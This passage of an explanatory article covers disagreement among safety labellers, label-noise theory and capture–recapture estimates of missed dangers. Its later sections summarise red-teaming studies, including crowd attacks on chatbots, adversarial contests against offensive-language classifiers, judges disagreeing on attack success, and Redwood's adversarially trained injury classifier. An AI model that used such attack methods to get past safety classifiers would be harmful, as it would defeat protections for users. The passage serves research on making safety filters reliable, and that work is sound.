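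This pattern suggests that the original labels had missed some disguised requests. The new labels were also slightly better for training. Replacing the old labels and changing nothing else raised a classifier's F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the students' descriptions of intent raised it to 0.822. The study had no group that relabelled the prompts without writing down the intent, so it can't show how much writing it down helped the students.

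### What a majority vote discards

A majority label does not show that one labeller objected, as with the shoplifting advice. Majority voting also hides a classifier's failures, because the test labels usually come from a majority vote too. Suppose three labellers split two to one on half of the examples and agree on the rest. A classifier that reproduces every majority label will score 100%, but it will match only 83% of the individual labels.

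Gordon and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2021 for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. Their method, disagreement deconvolution, tests a classifier against individual labellers instead of the merged label, and the scores fall. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) say in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that this work shows standard metrics systematically overstate performance on subjective tasks.

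One alternative to a majority vote is to train on the full distribution of votes. If a share q of labellers marked an example unsafe, the penalty becomes

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p, the classifier's output, equals q. In the "scrawny" conversation, 34 of the 104 labellers did not choose "safe". If all of them had chosen "unsafe", q would be 0.33, and a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would block the reply. Training on the majority label would push p towards zero. However, p now estimates how many people would object, which can differ greatly from the probability of harm. If one labeller in 20 happens to be a pharmacist who recognises a deadly drug combination, q is 0.05 and the same filter lets it through.

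*SafeAtlas-VL* records disagreement more coarsely, in this case between three model judges. It sorts items into five levels, from "safe core", where all three judges agree, through three disputed levels to "unsafe core". The share of unsafe items rose with each level.

Developers can also train a model to predict each labeller separately and decide later how much each labeller's judgement should count. If p_a is the predicted probability that labeller a would mark an example unsafe, the final score is the weighted sum Σ w_a p_a, where the weights w_a add to 1. Equal weights give a simple average. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the developer gives chosen demographic groups more weight. For a post about Muslims, for example, Muslim labellers could fill half the jury even if they were a small part of the original pool.

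Results so far are mixed. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of a small classifier on HateXplain, a dataset in which three people marked each post as hateful, offensive or normal:

| Training method | Accuracy when labellers agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed | Confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Distribution of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
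| Each labeller separately, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Neither alternative made the classifier more accurate on disputed posts. Accuracy is a harsh test here, because it requires one correct answer and people couldn't agree on one for these posts. The drop in confidence is more useful, because a developer could send uncertain cases to a person for review. Muhumuza and colleagues point out that averaging the separate predictions discards much of what the third version might have learned about minorities. They could not test a jury because HateXplain has no demographic information.

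*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared jury learning with other methods, including a new one that sends examples to different parts of a network according to the labeller's demographics. The new method predicted individual ratings best for every demographic group in a set of 107,620 potentially toxic comments. On DICES, where demographics predicted little, a fine-tuned language model without this routing did better. Movva and colleagues likewise found that labellers of the same race and gender often differed as much in their agreement with GPT-4 as labellers in general. A jury chosen by demographics may therefore leave out the differences that matter most for a particular danger, such as medical training.

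Using a language model to simulate the missing labellers is cheaper than recruiting them, but the evidence that it works is weak. GPT-4 could not predict which DICES conversations one racial group would find less safe than another. Rastogi and colleagues had more success with a small model, whose ratings correlated with people's at about 0.23 when the prompt named a demographic group and at 0.02 when it did not. But only the prompt that named a group explained which end of the scale meant "unsafe", and that difference alone could account for the improvement.

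### Is a lone "unsafe" a perception, a value or a false alarm?

If 10 of 100 labellers mark a reply unsafe, they may have noticed something the other 90 missed, they may object to something everyone noticed, or they may be mistaken. Researchers disagree about which explanation to assume by default, and the evidence differs by kind of danger.

AIMS gives the best reason to think that some minorities of labellers notice harm that the majority misses. Adversarial prompts hide their purpose, and people who had to state that purpose found harm in many prompts labelled safe in WildGuardMix. According to Muhumuza and colleagues, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) argue that a majority can also be systematically wrong about offensive statements when the targeted group is a minority of the labellers. The patterns in DIVE fit this view. For example, Black labellers from Generation Z agreed with each other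 38% more than with everybody else, which could result from shared values but not from random mistakes.

HateXplain provides the clearest evidence of differing values, because its labellers highlighted the words behind their decisions. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that some labellers called hateful and others merely offensive. In 58% of the conflicting pairs, more than half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. Some pairs had chosen exactly the same words. These people evidently saw the same evidence but disagreed about whether it made the post hateful or merely offensive. But all of them had recognised the post as one or the other, so the result can't show that people who mark something "safe" have noticed the danger too.

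A result from DIVE is consistent with this. Rastogi and colleagues found that a random Black labeller's rating of harm to themselves was higher than a random White labeller's with a probability of 0.57. For harm to other people, the probability was 0.53. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from how people themselves react to an image, rather than from whether they can tell that it might hurt someone.

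False alarms are also common. The DICES labellers who marked the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply were doing the wrong task, and the team discarded 15% of its original labellers for poor work. In ModelCitizens, outsiders marked harmless posts as toxic more often than they missed toxic ones. The AIMS students judged many prompts safe that were originally labelled harmful.

These disagreements have more than one explanation. For insults and stereotypes, differing values probably explain much of the conflict, though the people targeted may also recognise meanings that others don't. For disguised requests or dangerous medical advice, a lone objector is more likely to have noticed something the other labellers would want to know. Developers could test this by showing the objector's reason to the others. If they change their marks, they had probably missed something. If they understand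 the reason but still disagree, the difference is probably one of values. If the objector withdraws the mark on a second look, it was a false alarm. None of these studies reports trying this, though it would take little work on a sample of disputed examples.

Without such a test, any fixed rule for handling minorities will make mistakes. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that the system flags whatever any group considers harmful. Their rules can only count against a text's safety, so this would keep every real warning and every false alarm in the added rules.

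### When everybody agrees

None of these methods can recover a danger that no labeller marked. If all 104 people label an answer with a fatal drug combination as safe, q is zero, and a model that predicts each labeller's judgment learns "safe" for all 104. Choosing a different jury doesn't change the result. Oesterling and colleagues' method finds no conflicting rules to compare, and it can't form a rule about the combination if GPT-4o never listed it as a concept. Three model judges that also miss the danger would place the answer in the "safe core".

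Choosing which examples to relabel can have the same weakness. Ferrao and colleagues picked prompts on which a set of classifiers was uncertain. Classifiers that have learned the same blind spot will be confidently wrong about it, so prompts in that blind spot would never reach the students. DIVE began with images that somebody had submitted as unsafe, so at least one person had objected to every image in it.

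Agreement can break down when someone with different knowledge joins the panel. One pharmacist could turn a unanimous "safe" into a dispute worth investigating, while a hundred more labellers without pharmacological knowledge would leave the label unchanged. But a developer has to think of asking a pharmacist, and can't tell from the existing labels that one is needed.

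## When do more labels cancel mistakes, and when does the classifier learn them?

Adding labellers corrects some mistakes and makes others more likely. Under a majority vote, a larger panel is more likely to catch a danger if fewer than half of the people a developer might hire would miss it, and more likely to miss it if more than half would. Much the same happens when a classifier trains on the labels, and a short formula shows why.

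### What a classifier estimates

Let x be one kind of example, such as answers that recommend a particular pair of medicines. Let η(x) be the true probability that an example of this kind is dangerous. It is 1 if the combination harms everyone, and lower if the danger depends on something outside the example, such as the user's other illnesses. Let m(x) be the miss rate, the probability that a labeller marks a dangerous example of this kind safe. Let f(x) be the false-alarm rate, the probability that a labeller marks a harmless one unsafe.

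A labeller can arrive at "unsafe" by noticing a real danger, with probability (1 − m)η, or by flagging a harmless example, with probability f(1 − η). The probability of an "unsafe" label is therefore

η̃(x) = (1 − m(x)) η(x) + f(x) (1 − η(x)).

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) studies what a classifier can learn from labels that follow this formula. Training pushes the classifier's output, p, towards the share of "unsafe" labels, so a flexible model with plenty of data ends up estimating η̃ instead of η. If half of the examples of some kind are dangerous, and labellers miss 40% of those and wrongly flag 10% of the rest, p settles near 0.35 instead of 0.5.

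If the example is certainly dangerous, η is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − m. A classifier with a threshold of one half then learns to call it "safe" when m is above one half. At a miss rate of 0.6, 40% of the labels are "unsafe", and more labels from the same pool of people would only make the estimate of 40% more precise.

Dangers that are merely probable get lost at lower miss rates. The general condition comes from Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*. When an example is more likely dangerous than not, and m + f is below 1, the labels point to the right verdict only if

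m − f < (2η − 1)(1 − m − f).

For η = 1 this again gives m < 0.5. But if such examples are dangerous 70% of the time and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a miss rate of 0.31 is already too high.

### From five labellers to a hundred and one

Suppose five people independently label a dangerous answer and each has a 0.3 chance of missing it. The majority is wrong if three, four or all five miss it:

10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.16.

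A single labeller would be wrong 30% of the time, so the vote nearly halves the error. With a miss rate of 0.6, the same sum gives 0.68, which is worse than asking one person. Larger panels widen the gap:

| Labellers | Majority wrong, miss rate 0.3 | Majority wrong, miss rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 98% |

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, used this calculation to work out when a second or third label is worth buying. For simplicity, they assumed that a labeller is equally accurate on every item. Under that assumption, a vote among equally good labellers is more accurate than any one of them, as long as each is right more than half the time. If some labellers are much better than others, the best one alone can beat the vote. If accuracy varies from item to item, adding labellers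 who are good on average can still make the vote less accurate on one kind of danger.

A hypothetical set of 100 dangerous answers contains 95 of familiar kinds, which a labeller misses 10% of the time, and five of an unfamiliar kind, which a labeller misses 60% of the time. On average, one labeller catches 87.5 of the 100, a majority of five catches 95.8, and a majority of 101 catches 95.1. But detection of the unfamiliar kind falls from 40% with one labeller to 32% with five and 2% with 101.

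### Agreement with a common cause

The labellers in this example never confer, but their mistakes are correlated because an answer that one labeller misses is more likely to be of the unfamiliar kind, which the others are also more likely to miss. The correlation is about 0.11. When every pair of votes has correlation r, the average of n votes is only as stable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the average of a thousand labellers' votes is only about as stable as the average of ten independent votes.

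Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that if shared causes of error can push a panel's accuracy below chance, its majority vote can't become perfectly reliable. In the example, the majority's misses settle at five in 100 as the panel grows.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that its members vote independently and are each right more than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a tension between those two conditions. Voters share evidence, concepts and methods, so their votes are independent only among cases where all these influences are the same. Some of those cases will be misleading, and most voters will get them wrong. Danger labels have the same difficulty. Labellers' mistakes may well be independent among answers about one drug interaction, but the miss rate there may exceed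 one half. The average miss rate looks fine when all dangers are pooled, but the mistakes are then no longer independent.

Ignoring shared blind spots can make a quality-control system far too confident. Suppose the system uses only the labellers' average error rates, which are 12.5% for missing dangers and 5% for wrongly flagging harmless answers. It will treat each "safe" mark as 0.95/0.125 = 7.6 times more likely for a harmless answer than for a dangerous one. Starting from even odds, five "safe" marks in a row raise the odds that the answer is safe to about 25,000 to 1. But if the answer contains a danger that no labeller notices, five "safe" marks are about as likely with the danger as without it, so they should barely change the odds.

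Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that methods which treat reviewers' judgements as independent can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label when the reviewers share a bias. Their method considers two explanations for agreement, that the label is right and that the reviewers share a bias. It then chooses whether to accept the label, order another inspection, request a new label or send the item to an arbitrator. In experiments where shared bias made repeated inspections unreliable, this cut the expected cost by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. The gain is modest, and the developer has to specify the possible biases in advance, which is hard for a blind spot.

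Weighting labellers by their reliability has a similar problem. The Dawid–Skene model estimates the true labels and each labeller's error rate together, but without known answers, its estimates depend largely on how well the labellers agree with one another. A pharmacist who keeps contradicting 19 other labellers about medicines could be given the highest error rate on the panel.

Language models now do much of the labelling, and panels of them also make shared mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a right answer that only one model gives, though some of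 those answers may have been lucky guesses.

### What a lower threshold can recover

A developer can set the filter to block answers that only a minority of labellers object to. With a threshold of 0.1, it blocks a certainly dangerous answer if at least 10% of labellers object. An answer with a miss rate of 0.6 scores 0.4, well above the threshold.

This works only if the classifier trains on the individual marks. If the developer takes a majority vote first, the classifier learns how often a majority says "unsafe". For an answer that 40% of labellers mark unsafe, that frequency is 0.32 with panels of five and 0.02 with panels of 101. A filter that blocks answers scoring above 0.1 would therefore block this one if the panels had five labellers but pass it if they had 101.

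False alarms limit how low the threshold can go. A harmless answer's score is f, the share of labellers who wrongly flag it, so a useful threshold has to be above the scores of most harmless answers and below the dangerous answers' scores of 1 − m. The deadly drug combination that only one labeller in 20 recognises scores 0.05. A threshold of 0.04 would catch it, but would also catch every harmless answer that more than 4% of labellers wrongly flag.

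If no labeller spots the combination, m is 1, the score is zero and no useful threshold can catch the answer. Lowering the threshold could even do harm. A few labellers may flag a careful answer that warns about overdoses, giving it a higher score than the deadly answer, so the filter would block the warning first.

Even when some labellers do notice a danger, choosing the right threshold takes more than weighing the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Menon and colleagues work out the correction for the simple case in which misses and false alarms are equally likely, both with probability f(x). To block everything whose true probability of danger is above t, the developer has to block wherever the probability of an "unsafe" label is above

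t + f(x)(1 − 2t).

For a threshold of t = 0.1 and an error rate of 20%, the corrected cut-off is 0.26. Kinds of example with different error rates need different cut-offs, and the developer seldom knows those rates. Random noise leaves the threshold unchanged only at t = 0.5.

### What the theorems guarantee

Menon and colleagues prove that noisy labels can be enough to find the best possible classifier. Their theorem allows the error rate to vary between kinds of example, but for each kind the miss rate must equal the false-alarm rate, and both must be below one half. It also assumes a flexible model and, in effect, unlimited data. Under these conditions, a classifier's excess error on the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error on the noisy ones, where ρ is the highest error rate for any kind of example. The multiplier is 2.5 when ρ is 0.3 and 10 when ρ is 0.45.

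These conditions hold when a distracted labeller sometimes clicks the wrong button, but not when the danger is a hidden drug interaction, which labellers often miss even though they rarely flag harmless medical advice.

Another theorem by Menon and colleagues allows misses and false alarms to differ, subject to a technical limit on how the difference varies. It requires labellers to make the most mistakes on borderline examples and the fewest on clear ones. A classifier trained on such labels can still rank examples correctly from least to most dangerous. Menon and colleagues tested this kind of noise on handwritten sixes and sevens. With 30% of the training labels flipped, mostly on digits that were hard to tell apart, an algorithm suited to this noise was still 95.7% accurate. With 44.6% flipped, it was 80.9% accurate. A blind spot has the opposite pattern, because labellers make the most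 mistakes on answers that an expert would call clearly dangerous.

Cannings and colleagues show that if every label has the same chance of being wrong, some standard methods still approach the best possible classifier with up to half of the labels wrong. But linear discriminant analysis, an older technique that separates two classes with a straight boundary, almost always settles on the wrong boundary unless the classes are equally common, which safe and unsafe answers rarely are.

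All of these results assume that m + f is below 1 for every kind of example, which means that a dangerous example is always more likely to be labelled "unsafe" than a harmless one of the same kind. Theorists still rely on this condition, for instance in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026). If everybody misses a danger, m = 1 for that danger, so the theorems don't cover it.

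Even when the condition holds, noisy labels may not be enough to train the best possible classifier. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) let misses and false alarms vary freely as long as m + f never exceeds a limit ρ below 1. They prove that for any training method, there is a situation where its expected error is at least ρ/16 above the best possible, however many noisy labels it has.

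Their proof describes two possible worlds that produce identical labels. In an example with ρ at 0.8, the worlds differ over one doubtful kind of answer. In the first, five in six of these answers are dangerous and labellers miss 40% of the dangerous ones. In the second, one in six is dangerous and labellers wrongly flag 40% of the harmless ones. Labellers mark exactly half of the answers unsafe in both worlds. The right policy is to block these answers in the first world and allow them in the second, but a classifier that has only the labels cannot distinguish the two worlds. Im and Grigas conclude that developers need either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

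A total blind spot is a simpler example of the same point, though it breaks the limit on m + f. If a drug combination is harmless in one world and deadly in another, but nobody knows it is deadly, every label is "safe" in both worlds.

The ρ/16 bound describes a worst case, and the error on real datasets can be much lower. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) show in *Label Noise* that the error that more data can't remove depends on how often the most likely noisy label differs from the most likely true one, which can be much rarer than wrong labels overall. They studied CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that people sorted into ten classes. In its noisiest version, about 40% of the labels are wrong, but they estimate that the most likely label is wrong for at most 4% of the images. A simple classifier trained on those labels, using visual features from a model that had learned without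 labels, reached 95.7% accuracy. Having ten classes helps because mistakes can be spread over nine wrong answers, whereas a danger label can be wrong in only one way.

By the same logic, a safety dataset in which only 1% of the labels are wrong could leave a classifier unable to recognise one kind of danger if all the mistakes are in examples of it. Scattered mistakes can also harm a model that memorises them. Zhu and colleagues found that a large network trained from scratch on the noisy labels got steadily worse as the noise increased, while the simple classifier barely changed.

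### Where to spend a few clean labels

If developers can afford some clean labels, they need to decide which examples to recheck. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, offer a rule for developers who can put upper limits on the error rates. An example is more likely safe than dangerous if the probability of an "unsafe" label is below

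(1 − highest miss rate) / 2,

and more likely dangerous than safe if that probability is above

(1 + highest false-alarm rate) / 2.

If labellers never miss more than 60% of any kind of danger and never wrongly flag more than 10% of any kind of harmless answer, the two cut-offs are 0.20 and 0.55. The developer can trust the verdicts outside that range and pay experts to relabel a random sample of the examples inside it. The sample is needed because the trusted verdicts leave out all the doubtful examples.

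Under this rule, a developer who takes blind spots seriously can trust far fewer "safe" verdicts. If labellers might miss 95% of some kind of danger, the lower cut-off drops to 0.025. If they might miss all of it, the cut-off is zero, and the developer can't trust any "safe" verdict without checking. The experts would then have to sample from the answers that everybody agreed on, which most developers would see as the least useful place to spend money.

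### When the test has the same gap

Suppose a test set contains 100 dangerous answers and the labellers catch 80. A classifier trained on similar people's labels flags the same 80. Recall is the share of dangerous answers that a classifier catches. This classifier's recall is 100% when measured against the labels (80 out of 80), but its true recall is 80% (80 out of 100).

A better classifier could score worse on this test. A classifier that flagged the same 80 answers and ten of the 20 that the labellers missed would have a true recall of 90%. Its measured recall would still be 100%, but the ten extra answers would count as false alarms. Its measured precision, the share of flagged answers that are labelled unsafe, would therefore be 89% instead of 100%, and a developer comparing scores would choose the classifier that misses all 20.

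Incomplete test labels distort recall when the classifier tends to miss the same dangers as the labellers. If their misses were unrelated, a classifier that caught 80% of all the dangers would also catch about 80% of the labelled ones, and measured recall would be about right. Training a classifier on labels from the same kind of people who labelled the test set tends to make their misses overlap. Testing against labels from people with different expertise should therefore give a more accurate figure, even if those people miss just as many dangers.

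### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Independent misses also allow a developer to estimate how many dangers nobody found. Suppose two reviewers separately check the same batch of answers. One finds 80 dangers, the other finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The reviewer with 80 found 48 of the other's 60, or 80%. If that reviewer catches 80% of all dangers, the 80 finds must be 80% of the total, so the total is about 100:

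total ≈ (80 × 60) / 48 = 100.

Together the reviewers found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different dangers, so they both missed about eight.

The method is called capture–recapture, because ecologists use it to count animals by marking some and seeing how many marked ones are in a later catch. Software engineers adopted it in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Epidemiologists use it to estimate what share of cases a reporting system picks up. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013*, for example, divides the number of reported cases by the estimated true number. A developer could likewise estimate recall without assuming the labels are complete, by dividing the number of dangers that labellers caught by an estimated total.

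The estimate depends on strong assumptions. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists several, including that the two searches are independent and that every member of the population is equally likely to be found. Dangers aren't equally likely to be found, since some are obvious and others are subtle. When both reviewers find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate comes out too low.

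Suppose there are 100 dangers and the reviewers again find 80 and 60, but 56 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 86. The reviewers have found 84 different dangers, so the developer would conclude that about two remain, when the true number is 16. Dangers that neither reviewer can recognise don't affect the estimate at all. If the original batch also held 40 of these, the counts would still be 80, 60 and 48, and the estimate would still be 100, although the true total would be 140.

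This kind of dependence is common. In *Towards Confidence with Capture-recapture Estimation*, Rong, Liu and colleagues (2017) found it in most of the software-inspection datasets they examined. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes a medical example, in which the doctors who code diagnoses for France's hospital database often also report cases to the other registers, so a case missing from one list is likely to be missing from the rest.

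Two lists aren't enough to tell whether they are independent, so that review recommends using at least three. Inspections may need more. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. A third or fourth reviewer helps with dangers that some reviewers notice more easily than others, but not with a blind spot that all of them share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds a similar limit for AI models. Counting the contradictions that models share gives a minimum for their shared error without any true labels, but it misses shared errors that are consistent with one another.

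Choosing reviewers with different training should make their misses less alike, but it can make the estimate too high instead of too low. If a pharmacist finds mostly medical dangers and a security engineer finds mostly technical ones, their lists will barely overlap and the formula will overestimate the total. An overestimate leads to some unnecessary checking, whereas an underestimate could lead the developer to stop looking.

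## How does red teaming decide which dangers get labelled?

Capture–recapture and the other checks on labellers start from an existing batch of answers, and red teamers decide much of what goes into it. A dangerous answer becomes an unsafe training example only if somebody thinks of provoking it, the model produces it, and a judge recognises the danger. If no red teamer thinks of asking about medicines, or the model never recommends the deadly drug combination, the dataset has no example of it. If the model does recommend it but the judge doesn't know it is deadly, the dataset has an example marked safe.

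### Where the list of harms comes from

Most red teams start from a list of harms that somebody else wrote. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Researchers reused an existing list of risks in 53 of the papers, used no list in 19 and proposed a new one in four. They wrote their own definition of harm in five papers and gave none in 23. In most of the remaining papers, they borrowed a definition from earlier work or let an automated judge decide what was harmful.

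People who reuse a list of harm categories seldom check what it leaves out, though reusing one does let them compare results with earlier work. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. One considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category of a published taxonomy. Another mostly chose requests for illegal advice, which seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. A third had found that most of the harmful requests in BeaverTails were rewordings of the same few actions, so a dataset can cover many categories with little variety within each.

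Red teamers can also collect attacks first and sort them later. One interviewee fixed 22 categories in advance, while another read users' real attempts to misuse a chatbot and then grouped them into six. Grouping afterwards can reveal a danger nobody predicted, though the grouping depends on what the researcher notices while reading.

All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science. None had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming, although one said that only professionals could judge instructions for making poison gas. Nineteen studied only single exchanges, which would make it hard to find dangers that build up over many messages, such as some of the harm from the sycophantic GPT-4o. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are weak evidence about practice inside the largest AI companies.

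A dataset can cover a harm in one language but not in another. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 safety datasets that include Hausa, Swahili or French, and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili. Some text that its creators described as native was machine-translated from English, and a translated prompt can only test for a danger that its English-speaking author thought of. Several datasets were new annotations of the same raw text.

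Developers may also fix whatever is easiest to test. Onuoha and colleagues cite a study in which about 83% of single-message attacks in Swahili drew an unsafe response from a 2023 model. By 2026 such attacks had largely stopped working, but attacks spread over a conversation in the same low-resource languages still succeeded about 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Onuoha and colleagues link this to the shortage of carefully reviewed data in those languages. Their audit can't establish that the shortage is the cause, since attacks spread over a conversation may be harder to defend against in any language.

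### Who attacks, and what they gain by it

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest that Facebook researchers set up between crowd workers and a classifier for offensive language. Workers wrote messages that they considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger online, and earned a point whenever the classifier labelled one safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on those messages and repeated the contest. Over three rounds of 1,000 messages each, the workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 to 2.56 and then 1.6.

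When the researchers asked for offensive messages without a contest, 18.2% contained profanity. By the third round of the contest only 1.2% did, and workers had turned to negation, figures of speech and remarks that are offensive only to someone with the right background knowledge. A classifier trained on the contest messages reached an F1 score of 0.676 on new messages of the same kind, compared with 0.418 for one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. The researchers then let workers reply within a conversation, where an innocent sentence can become an insult, and the average score rose again to 2.89.

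A contest like this is good at finding dangers that people recognise but a classifier misses. It can't supply examples of dangers that people miss, because workers had to consider a message offensive before submitting it.

Anthropic gave its attackers more freedom. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 US crowd workers to make a chatbot behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. They collected 38,961 attacks, but about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of them. Most workers were paid a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template to request insults about one target after another.

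The resulting dataset was large but had conspicuous gaps. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common topics. Nobody asked for malicious computer code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's staff found a class of role-play attacks that doesn't appear in the dataset. When reviewers sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks under 20 topics, they often had to choose "Other".

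Some workers asked the model for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers could tell a working recipe from a useless one. People also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Agreement between the attacker and three reviewers, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 on a five-point scale. Agreement rose to 0.55 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no and left out the attacker's rating.

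By 2024, language models were doing most of this work. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 92,000 items in 13 risk categories inspired by an earlier taxonomy. Models wrote most of the prompts and answers, and GPT-4 labelled the answers. When people checked 500 items, they agreed with 92% of GPT-4's labels for harmful prompts and 82% of its labels for harmful answers. Three people labelled each item in a separate test set, and they agreed only moderately on harm (kappa of 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for answers).

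Researchers who design a dataset can request examples in every category, so they are less likely than a crowd to end up with tens of thousands of attacks and none about code, but they have to think of the categories. To make the attacks realistic, Rao and colleagues took tactics from real conversations, which they found by running OpenAI's Moderation API over chat logs. If the filter missed an attack, that attack's tactics could not enter the collection. The filter also labelled the 1,888 prompts from real users in the training set.

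Later projects can inherit these choices. WildGuardMix includes some prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The students who relabelled hard WildGuardMix prompts for Ferrao and colleagues used WildGuard's category definitions, so they had little reason to look for kinds of harm that the definitions left out.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

Red teams often produce more answers than people can read. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who had helped run a competition that generated over two million chats. Researchers therefore usually use software to determine which attacks succeeded, and the choice of software can change the result.

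Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers, which two older Llama models had produced under one type of attack. The paper's first author also labelled every answer and counted 48 successful attacks. All eight judges agreed that 918 answers were failed attacks and that ten were successful. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the author's 48 successes, so the verdict on most of the successful attacks depended on which judge a researcher used.

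OpenAI's Moderation API missed 35 of the 48 answers that the author had counted. Of those 35, 23 were answers to requests for misinformation, a category the filter doesn't have. It also flagged 45 answers that the author had not counted. Most were refusals, apparently flagged because they contained words such as "bomb". Llama-3 was more vulnerable than Llama-2 according to the API's scores, but less vulnerable according to another classifier's. The author's labels showed little difference between the two models.

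Some of these conflicts are errors, but others come from different ideas of success. One judge counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The author counted instructions for a weapon even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if someone might plausibly believe it and cause harm. The author's labels are also an imperfect standard, since they come from one person with limited knowledge. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can program can check whether code would run, yet may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

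### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether repeated attacks and retraining could make one kind of failure extremely rare (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, and a classifier had to block the new sentence if it described someone being injured. The researchers chose injuries partly because they expected people without special training to recognise them easily.

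They still needed a detailed definition of injury. Read in the most natural way, the new sentence had to describe an injury to a living person or animal, or reveal that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to begin by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a cut or bruise. Illness and death also counted. More than 100 people labelled examples, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Redwood tested labellers on ten examples with known answers and checked some of their later work. When a labeller chose "unsure", the researchers trained the classifier to treat the sentence as describing an injury.

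The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples. Three rounds of attacks followed:

1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful passages, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still passed. After labelling, this added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. This added 4,904 examples.

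After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier, replacing some of the old examples with the new ones to keep the total the same.

They then blocked any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. If the scores were reliable probabilities, this would mean treating a miss as roughly 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The filter blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the story model could generate replacements, and people liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

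The final classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious examples in an ordinary test set of 100,033. The original classifier, trained without any of the attacks, also missed two, and one version in between missed three. The strict threshold therefore explains most of the low miss rate, and training on the attacks made no measurable difference to failures on ordinary stories.

They did make new failures harder to find. Without the tool, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the final one. With the tool, the time rose from 13 minutes to 26.

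Ziegler and colleagues had two people label each test example and sent disagreements to a third. The first two disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary examples and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Even 0.39% amounts to 391 disagreements, far more than the two or three injurious examples that the classifier missed. In the end, 2,447 ordinary examples were labelled injurious, about six for every disagreement. If both labellers overlooked an injury, that example would not be among the 2,447.

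Disagreement was higher on adversarial examples partly because of the task. Contractors needed passages that the classifier would label safe but other people would label injurious, and such passages are easiest to find near the boundary between the two. Many of the passages they found only implied an injury, for example by hinting that somebody had died earlier. The test labellers were also mistakenly given no "unsure" option, so they labelled many doubtful passages as injurious.

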